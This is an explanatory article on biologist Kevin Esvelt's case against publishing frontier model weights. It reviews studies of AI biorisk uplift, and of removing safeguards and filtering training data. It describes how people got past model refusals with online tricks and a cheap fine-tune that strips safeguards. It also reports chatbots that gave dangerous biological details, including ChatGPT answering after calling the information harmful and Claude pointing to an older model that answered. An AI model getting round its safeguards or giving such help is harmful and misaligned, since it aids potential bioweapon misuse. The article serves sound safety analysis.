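# Kevin Esvelt's argument against releasing the weights of frontier AI models

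## Who Kevin Esvelt is and how he came to oppose open release

Kevin Esvelt is an American biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on preventing pandemics. Since 2023 he has argued that AI companies should not publish the weights of their most capable models. He reasons that nobody can take published weights back and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, so publication would give many more people the means to cause a pandemic. Sceptics answer that chatbots repeat information already on the internet, and that making a virus takes years of laboratory practice.

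### Weights, safeguards and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers and alter it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send their questions there. Llama-2 is an open-weight model because Meta let anyone download its weights. A model counts as open-weight even if its developer keeps the code and training data private.

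Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The most common is training the model to refuse them. People rate the model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse and repair the safeguards when someone finds a way around them. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. People who have a model's weights might fine-tune it for ordinary work, such as drafting contracts, or to make it stop refusing harmful requests.

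### An advocate of open research

Esvelt became known for his work on gene drive, a way of spreading an engineered change through a wild population. Normally a parent passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. In 2013 Esvelt realized that scientists could insert CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, into an organism's genome beside the engineered change. When the altered animal mates with a wild one, CRISPR cuts the wild copy in the offspring and the cell replaces it with the engineered copy, including CRISPR. The change therefore reaches far more than half of each generation. Gene drive might suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but it might also let one laboratory alter an ecosystem that many countries share.

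At first he told nobody about the idea, not even George Church, the geneticist who was then his adviser. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he recalled waking in a cold sweat the day after he had the idea and asking himself whether anyone could turn it into a weapon. He concluded that gene drive favours defence because it spreads slowly from parents to offspring, sequencing reveals it at once, and a second drive can overwrite the first. He shared the idea only after reaching that conclusion. When his group tested gene drive in yeast, they also built a second drive that successfully replaced the first.

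Gene drive also made him a campaigner for openness, because people cannot opt out of a change to their environment. He told MIT Technology Review that the technology "needs to be community-guided from the beginning". In 2016 he urged scientists in the journal *Nature* to open all experiments to public scrutiny, and he explained on the radio programme On the Media why he thought secrecy in science was dangerous as well as inefficient. His 2017 letter to *Science*, *Precaution*, included the advice "Make research open."

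He set limits on openness, though, well before he wrote about AI. The conference series EA Global posted his talk with Church as *George Church, Kevin Esvelt, & Nathan Labenz* (2017), with a subtitle that begins "Open until dangerous". In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) still wanted gene drive researchers to publish their plans in advance. For some work on viruses he wanted confidential review instead, since "it takes just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" information that others can use to do harm. In one paragraph he deliberately left out citations to avoid leading readers to the hazards he was describing. Five years later, he applied the same worry about irreversible publication to model weights.

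Esvelt has since co-founded two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation. SecureDNA offers makers of synthetic DNA a free system for checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences. He has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers of closed models, according to an April 2026 New York Times report, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. In the same report, he called on the industry to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users.

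### The worry before chatbots

Before chatbots, Esvelt feared the publication of scientific evidence that a particular virus, with a known genome, could start a pandemic. He warned a House subcommittee about this in December 2021, in testimony titled *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (2021). He repeated the warning to a Senate subcommittee on 3 August 2022, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt testifies before Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight* (2022). In the title of his Senate testimony, he claimed that credible identification of a pandemic virus would trigger "the immediate proliferation of agents as lethal as nuclear devices".

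The long version came that November in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Esvelt (2022) wrote that scientists can now build many viruses from a published genome and synthetic DNA, and that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skill to follow the simplest instructions. He based this estimate on the roughly 2,500 virology doctorates the United States had awarded in 20 years. He added at least three times as many scientists from neighbouring fields, for a total of 10,000, then tripled that because the country trains about a third of such people worldwide.

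This is an estimate of who could do the work if they tried. Virologists have disputed it, pointing to how long such work took them in graduate school. Esvelt replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that they are remembering research, in which most experiments fail, whereas the people he counts would only have to follow finished instructions.

On Esvelt's account, no publicly known virus that those 30,000 people could readily make in 2022 was likely to cause a new pandemic. The 1918 influenza virus, whose genome scientists published in 2005, killed at least 50 million people, but its descendants still circulate and have left most people with some immunity. Esvelt put the chance that it would spread again at about 5 per cent. Even that troubled him, because a 5 per cent chance of 20 million deaths is an expected toll of one million. A virus that did not face existing immunity would be far worse,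 and research programmes were looking for one with the aim of publishing what they found.

Such research is meant to prevent natural pandemics, so Esvelt compared the number of people it might save with the number it might kill. He estimated that there are over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses in nature as there are severe natural pandemics in a century. Any one virus that scientists identify therefore has less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. He then supposed a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would deliberately release it, or about one expected release per century. On these assumptions, identifying the virus would kill a hundred people for each one it saved, even if it let governments prevent the natural outbreak perfectly.

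The result depends almost wholly on the 1 per cent figure, and the evidence for it is thin. Esvelt called the figure conservative and cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had a trained virologist leading its weapons programme in the early 1990s. One man in several decades shows that a person can have both the skill and the intent, but one case is not enough to establish a yearly rate. If the rate were a hundred times lower, the expected harm would only about equal the benefit.

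The paper recommended that governments delay the spread of dangerous knowledge through a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses and by making those who disclose such knowledge liable for a catastrophe. Meanwhile, governments should build systems to detect new outbreaks and protective equipment to defend against them. Esvelt has continued to raise this concern since he took up AI. He opened his July 2024 Senate testimony, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, by discussing the thousands of skilled people who can already make viruses from synthetic DNA.

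### The class exercise of June 2023

Esvelt had treated the need for training as a barrier. If chatbots could tutor people who lacked that training, the figure of 30,000 would be too low. He tested this in Safeguarding the Future, a course he helped teach at MIT, and Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*. Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper, with some help from GPT-4.

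Non-scientist students and instructors, none with graduate training in the sciences, formed three groups of three or four people. Each group had one computer and an hour to find out whether chatbots would help someone without expertise cause a pandemic. The chatbots included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and some open-source models.

By the end of the hour, the groups had the names of four candidate viruses, including the 1918 influenza virus, and an outline of how a person might obtain one and get around some of the existing checks. Two groups met a few refusals and got past them with tricks they found online, while the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that, once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to a great many people, including some with little laboratory experience. Esvelt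 had already worried in 2022 about scientists identifying such viruses. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a novice through the whole process, but attributed this more to gaps in public knowledge about viruses than to weaknesses in the models.

Soice and colleagues described their study as a classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They kept no detailed records, and the students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. There was no comparison group without chatbots, and participants could use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Nobody tried to carry out a plan in a laboratory. The exercise did show that the safeguards of early 2023 were poor, since beginners got past them within an hour.

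The authors recommended that outside experts evaluate new models before the public gets access, that developers filter hazardous papers out of the training data, and that every maker of synthetic DNA screen its orders. They did not oppose open release. They expected open-source communities to adopt safeguards voluntarily, because a single case of mass death would bring a backlash and very harsh regulation. Although open-source models were available to the groups, the paper does not compare them with closed ones.

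Also in 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. He packed the biological pieces ChatGPT had told him to buy, still unassembled, into a box of test tubes, and a colleague carried the box into a White House meeting on biological risks, The New York Times reported.

### From chatbots to weights

In the three-hour 80,000 Hours interview, Esvelt did not mention open models or releasing weights. He feared that language models could help untrained people obtain known viruses, and that later models might explain how to design something worse than nature has produced. His remedies were expert evaluation of new models, classifiers that recognise dangerous questions, and DNA screening. He expected trustworthy AI to be the long-run solution, because he had more hope of building responsible machines than of making everyone responsible.

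The omission makes sense given the models of the time. A user could talk a closed chatbot out of its refusals with a plausible story, as Esvelt pointed out in the interview, so keeping weights private gave little protection. The difference between open and closed models matters only once the safeguards on closed models start to work.

That was the situation that Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) set out to imagine in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Esvelt was the senior author and wrote the first draft of the paper, which appeared in October 2023 and reports a hackathon with two versions of Llama-2. The authors assumed a future model that reliably refuses dangerous requests and asked what would happen if its developer published the weights. The argument that they built on this, and that Esvelt has stood for since, comes down to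 four premises:

1. Release is irreversible. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies or control what anyone does with them.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, however good these were on the day of release, and can do so cheaply.
3. A capable model without safeguards makes a pandemic easier to cause. The model need not know any secrets; it is enough that it guides people through material they would otherwise struggle to find, understand and put to use.
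4. Past some level of capability, the harm from misuse outweighs the benefits of openness. Societies do not give everyone access to nuclear reactors, the authors observed, although open experiment might well improve the reactors.

Esvelt and his co-authors concluded from these that developers should not release the weights of models beyond that level, and should also guard them against theft. They thought this was necessary to prevent mass harm, but not sufficient. They had long championed open technology and had written open-source software themselves, and they said "we profoundly regret these findings". They thought the models of 2023 had "arguably" not crossed the threshold. They were sure that future models would, but they named no test that would tell a developer when its model had.

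## Why released weights cannot be recalled or kept safe

### What a developer gives up

A developer that regrets a release can delete the weights from its own site, but not from other people's computers. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" (quoted in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). Users also quickly post copies with the safeguards removed. Gopal and colleagues noted that such versions of Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter model appeared within two days of its release. Hundreds of them followed OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) reports that by November 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted about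 7,000 models deliberately tuned to lack safeguards.

The developer also loses the monitoring and repairs that protect a closed model. A person who runs downloaded weights at home sends the developer no data and can remove any protective software that came with them. A safeguard on an open model therefore has to be built into the weights, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* (2026) points out. A company that hosts an open model in the cloud may still be able to watch for misuse, though, as *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* (2026) mentions.

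Irreversibility matters because people keep discovering what a model can do long after its release. A developer that has been too cautious can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back if it publishes too early. Irreversibility does not make a release harmful in itself, since most published software is also impossible to recall.

### The hackathon

Esvelt's second premise, that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, was hard to test in 2023 because safeguards were so weak that models with and without them might have behaved much alike. Gopal and colleagues wanted to learn about a future model whose safeguards worked, so they told participants to be openly malicious. Llama-2 would refuse a person who announced that he was a terrorist, just as a perfectly safeguarded model would refuse dangerous help to everyone, whatever story they told. Its answers to open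 malice could therefore represent the future model's answers to any dangerous request. Giving the same requests to an altered version would show how much of that protection remained once the weights were public.

Seventeen people from MIT and the Boston area took part, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none specialised in virology. Each played a "compulsively forthright bioterrorist" trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and typed requests into two versions of Llama-2-70B side by side. One was Meta's chat version. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other to answer everything, and the researchers had then trained it further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web for papers that the models suggested.

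Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to make only openly malicious requests. The original model almost always refused these, and after one refusal it often refused more innocent follow-up questions too. The altered version nearly always tried to help, though its answers often began with remarks about ethics or the law. All but one of the participants found it much more useful than the original.

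No participant got all the information needed to obtain the virus. One came very close, and may have fallen short only because the altered model gave poor information at a critical point. Both models invented facts and references, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time. Several participants nevertheless concluded that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain the virus.

Esvelt had drawn up a checklist of the information a person would need. The researchers then asked the altered model directly for each item the participants had failed to find, and it supplied every one. They estimated that a user who could recognise wrong answers could get through the easiest route in half an hour. These results are stronger evidence of what the model contained than of what a beginner could get out of it, because the team already knew what to ask.

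The original model contained the same information, and a user could extract it by tricking the model, though this took a lot of work. Refusal training had taught Llama-2 to refuse requests for the information but had not removed it, so a little more training could make it accessible again.

Gopal and colleagues' hackathon was too limited to support their conclusion that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread dangerous abilities "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were. They tested one model, whose main safeguard was refusal training. Their results don't show what would happen with a model that had never learned the dangerous material and so had none to reveal. The hackathon also lacked a group that used only the internet, so it could not measure how much either version of the model helped.

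### The price of an altered model

Training Llama-2-70B took Meta 1,720,320 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. A server with eight GPUs rented for about $15 to $25 an hour in 2023, so the training would have taken 215,040 server-hours and cost between $3.2 million and $5.4 million, which Gopal and colleagues gave as roughly $3–6 million. Creating the altered version cost $200, so training the model was 15,000 to 30,000 times as expensive as removing its safeguards.

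Only a few rich organisations could have built such a model, so few people could have made one without safeguards. Publishing the weights gives everyone the part that was expensive to build. The $200 figure doesn't include the skill needed to remove the safeguards, but only one person has to do that work, and everyone else can download the result. Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but it has become far more accessible and popular in recent months, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

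Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand further training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that most such safeguards fail within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled one technique they tested, which scrambles a model's handling of dangerous topics. A company adapting a model to its own business might disable such a safeguard by accident.

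OpenAI took this into account before it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, under controlled conditions, and judged that even then it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made this judgement without outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Still, OpenAI's approach is the sensible one if Esvelt's second premise is right, because a developer that expects people to strip out the safeguards should test the model without them before deciding whether to release it.

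### Closed models leak too

The hackathon simulated a world in which closed models reliably refuse dangerous requests. Closed models still did not do this in April 2026, when The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that Esvelt and other experts had shared with it. Google's Gemini had ranked threats to livestock for Esvelt by the damage they could do, and Anthropic's Claude had given him a recipe for a new toxin. ChatGPT told him that the information he wanted was "too easy to repurpose for harm", then gave him a version of it anyway. When the reporters tried a standard trick on ChatGPT, it discussed the virus that had been the subject of Esvelt's White House demonstration nearly three years earlier.

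The companies disputed the danger. An OpenAI spokesperson said the example from ChatGPT did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause harm. Google's biologists thought the Gemini conversations contained only harmless public information. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act.

Companies closed some of the gaps. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including one that had produced 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters to stop it from discussing a particular threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about that threat, Claude refused but suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said Anthropic had deliberately made Claude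 suggest older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information.

These leaks narrow the difference between open and closed models, at least for now. If the conversations were as dangerous as Esvelt believes, closed models already give determined users some of what he fears from open ones. If the companies are right that the conversations were harmless, similar text from an open model is not much to worry about either.

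Developers of closed models can still repair them after release. Anthropic could withdraw its older versions of Claude at any time, whereas Meta cannot withdraw Llama-2. Esvelt (2025) drew the same distinction in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, his slides for the California Assembly in May 2025. He wrote that developers had patched closed models on numerous occasions, while open-weight models could not be patched in the same way but "remain less capable for the moment". Developers can only repair a gap that someone has found, however. "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix," he told The New York Times. The case for keeping weights private therefore depends on how well companies use their control over the models.

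### Adding back what the developer left out

In August 2026 Esvelt discussed a model whose makers had tried to put the safeguard into the training data. Scientists at the Arc Institute in California had used Evo, a model that works with DNA instead of text, to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the designs, and 16 were working viruses, which might one day help treat infections that resist antibiotics. They had trained Evo without viruses that infect humans or similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi. The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo therefore could not design viruses that would threaten people.

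Esvelt told GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the work had been extremely safe, but added, "The problem is, once it's been done, it's been done." He meant first that the scientists had shown that the method works, so someone else could train a new model on human viruses. That would be just as true if the Arc Institute had kept Evo's weights secret, so this is his older worry about publishing discoveries rather than an argument against open weights in particular.

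He then said there's "really not much stopping people" from taking a model with open weights and training it on the virus data its makers left out, without having to train a new one from scratch.

Wei, Che and colleagues had already tried something like this with Evo 2, a model from the same family, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). They fine-tuned it on some of the viruses missing from its original training data but held back one species to test how well it could predict unfamiliar DNA. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one GPU, it predicted the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. More distantly related viruses were much harder to predict. In one family, the model improved by about a fifth but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it did not improve significantly.

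Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect human viruses with laboratory measurements. The correlation between them rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is still weak, but it is close to that of a model whose developers had not filtered the data. Esvelt was right that people can restore some of the missing ability very cheaply. But predicting a virus's DNA is much less than designing a virus that works, which Wei and colleagues did not attempt. Three of the co-authors work at SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded.

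### How long does data filtering last?

Evo's makers were using data filtering, the most promising technical answer to Esvelt's second premise and one he advocated early on. In the paper on the 2023 class exercise, Soice and colleagues argued that a model cannot disclose or reason with information it lacks. They estimated that developers could remove nearly all of the risk by filtering out under 1 per cent of the publications in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They accepted that this would make models less useful for research in the affected fields, chiefly virology, but regarded such uses as distant and theoretical. That view is harder to defend now that a model has designed working viruses for possible use in medicine.

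By May 2025, Esvelt and his colleagues had compiled the list of publications by asking experts which topics were most relevant to large-scale misuse, then searching the literature for papers on them. The full version covered 1 per cent of PubMed. Esvelt told the California legislators that many developers had the list, but he questioned whether they were using it. He also warned that its effectiveness was untested and that people could fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing papers or simply include them in a prompt. He concluded that sharing the weights of models able to give world-leading scientific advice appeared to create "major security vulnerabilities without any foreseeable solutions".

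Three months later, O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and no better than chance on one form of the test, but their other abilities did not suffer. The questions covered knowledge related to biological weapons and did not measure whether anyone could make one.

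The filtered models also resisted tampering unusually well. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the kind of material the filter had removed for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the other safeguards. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology as an additional defence, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

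Filtering did not help, however, when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage much as unfiltered models did. Adding a second safeguard made this harder, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. They observed that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. Esvelt would not be much reassured, since he thinks models are dangerous largely because they help people understand what they find.

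Ten thousand training steps are cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about $50, and concluded that anyone with suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100. They may overestimate what the attack achieves. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after that training. A complete reversal could therefore cost more, but it would have to cost far more to deter a determined group.

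Filtering training data may protect larger models better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they filtered by word, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered by document, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew, and filtering by word was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading method for making a finished model forget.

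Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models that work with proteins. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, then measured what it cost to restore the lost performance. The computing cost was roughly $15 for a model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for one with 3 billion. They think the cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but this is a guess. Their largest model, like those in the other filtering studies, was less than a tenth the size of Llama-2-70B. The team also has links to Esvelt, as Maiwald works at SecureBio and co-author Lennart Justen helped to organise the hackathon.

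These prices also apply only if the attacker already has the missing data. That is likely for viral proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be for other kinds of knowledge. The protein models relearned a family of viruses mainly from data on that family and learned little from data on related viruses, so restricting access to the data could keep a filter effective for longer. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that society may have to control either that data or the models. Scientists have already published the papers on Esvelt's own list, so it is rather late to restrict access to those.

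## Whether an open model makes a pandemic easier to cause

### The missing comparison

Even a model that answers every dangerous question adds no danger if the people asking could do just as well without it. Esvelt's third premise therefore depends on how much more people can do with a model than without one. Researchers call this improvement the model's uplift, and they call the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already allow its marginal risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites Sayash Kapoor and others (2024) for the second term. To measure uplift, a study needs a comparison group that attempts the same task with only the internet. If 12 in 100 people succeed with a model and 10 in 100 succeed without one, the model accounts for two of the 12 successes.

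Besides the internet, people can already use closed models and existing open ones, so releasing a new open model adds risk only if it is more capable than those models or more likely to help.

The hackathon that Gopal and colleagues ran compared a version of Llama-2 that would answer harmful requests with one that would not, but it did not compare either with a search engine. Critics soon objected that the study therefore could not show whether Llama-2 was more useful than Google. One author, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that such a comparison would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had discussed one but decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its claim about future ones.

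Jeff Kaufman thought the paper mixed two messages. He was a colleague of several of its authors at SecureBio. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that it showed pretty well that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards. To him, it also seemed intended to test whether the models of 2023 already helped people obtain the virus, but he wanted a comparison group without a language model to answer that. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17 per cent. He added that even this comparison would be imperfect, because outside a hackathon people can take a biology class or pay an expert to answer their questions.

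The author who replied to the critics defended the claim about future models by arguing that language models are useful because they act as cheap experts who can explain an experiment or help interpret its results. The author concluded that anyone who expects them to speed up drug research should expect them to help with weapons too. One critic answered that most of what a learner asks in a laboratory sounds innocent, so a closed model would answer it as well. If the danger comes from general teaching in biology, keeping the weights private does little to prevent it.

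Training models to refuse does not easily answer this objection, because people want models that can teach biology. The author replied that a company running a closed model can check who its users are and withhold the most dangerous details. Keeping the weights private would then protect against misuse only about as well as these safeguards work.

### The first controlled studies

In January 2024 two studies added the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. For the first, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models. Most worked in teams of three, with seven weeks and up to 80 hours to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Expert judges graded the plans and found no significant difference between the groups.

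OpenAI ran the second study with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each participant did five research tasks, covering the stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse requests. Again, the model did not significantly improve performance.

Esvelt discussed both studies in his slides for the California Assembly in May 2025. He noted that OpenAI had found neither a significant increase nor significant evidence that the two groups were equal. People differ so much in ability that a small study can easily miss a real effect. To show that a model makes no difference, researchers have to rule out every effect big enough to matter, which takes far more participants. RAND's 45 people produced only about 15 plans to compare.

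Esvelt accepted that models "arguably" gave people little uplift in early 2024. He thought that models still made too many errors and that people had not yet learned to get the relevant information out of them. Neither obstacle seemed likely to last. If progress continued at the same rate, he expected substantial uplift in one to three years, or between May 2026 and May 2028.

A few months earlier, Peppin and colleagues had looked at the same evidence and concluded instead that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological risk. They reviewed four studies: the 2023 class exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and one by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full details. The RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies all involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Peppin and colleagues asked for studies of the whole path from an idea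 to an attack. Their team included employees of Cohere and Mistral AI, which publish open-weight models.

They were right that nobody had demonstrated uplift. But they also concluded that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. Null results from studies this small cannot establish that, so in 2024 nobody knew whether the models meaningfully increased the risk.

### Tests at a computer

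The evidence about what models know has changed a great deal since then. In 2025 researchers at SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Some include images, and many require knowledge that scientists usually pick up through practice. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions from their own specialities. A year later, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52 per cent, higher than every expert.

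A high score does not show that the model would help a beginner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments questions from eight benchmarks, including the virology test. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, with either several language models or only the internet.

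Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those without and 22 per cent for experts using the internet. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher still when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the best results from them.

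On one benchmark, a long virology design problem, the models gave no advantage. Participants scored 58 per cent without them and 53 per cent with them. All participants on this problem had received the paper that explained the key method, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is why the groups did equally well. If so, the models helped people mainly by finding the right information and much less by explaining it, whereas Esvelt's argument relies on both. The result is only suggestive, though, because participants were mistakenly not shown part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

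Almost 90 per cent of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, although the models named in the study are all closed. So at the time of the study, an open model would have had little advantage in how readily it answered. This supports the critics who argued in 2023 that closed models would answer most of the questions anyway.

### From knowing to doing

Virology takes manual skill as well as knowledge. Someone who has read how to keep cells alive and free of contamination can still kill them, and a beginner may not see what went wrong. Peppin and colleagues made this a central objection to fears about chatbots. They argued that information is an early step towards an attack, and that a person would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. As evidence that few people have these, they cited Esvelt's own estimate of 30,000, which he had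 given to show how many people could already make a virus. His case against open models depends on whether a model can give that ability to people who lack it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants' only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, four hours on how to use language models. The people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

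Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended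 the wrong materials.

The researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that models hinder novices. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which is also weak because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. The study had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the actual completion rates.

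The trial is evidence against the view that chatbots would turn beginners into virologists by 2025. It does not rule out a smaller effect, which would still matter because a modest increase in a very large number of potential attackers could be serious. The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining the materials. On the other hand, participants could use the models only during the sessions, and the models have improved since.

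Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users get more out of a model because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* thought a skilled person with AI, such as a disgruntled virologist, was a more likely threat than a beginner. But such people already have most of what they need, and attacks by them are extremely rare even though, as Transformer points out, the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year. Esvelt's argument would be strongest for people in between, such as biologists who have worked in a laboratory but never with viruses. Neither of the 2026 studies tested this group.

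### How far open models trail

Almost all of this evidence concerns closed models. OpenAI tested GPT-4, Hong and colleagues used only closed models, and RAND did not say which models it used. The class exercise and the hackathon included open models, but neither had a comparison group that used only the internet. Researchers have therefore had to judge open models mostly by testing the models themselves and comparing them with closed ones.

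OpenAI ran the most direct test before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, when it fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, even the fine-tuned version, trained with access to the web, did worse than o3, the closed model that had beaten most virologists that spring. Closed models were still ahead, as Esvelt had said in May.

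Closed models have remained ahead of open-weight ones, but not by much. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best open-weight model then available, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. The research group Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months, though with a generous definition of catching up, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026).

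None of these figures is specific to biology, and the lag varies between fields. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the two leading open models matched closed models released four and five months earlier. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

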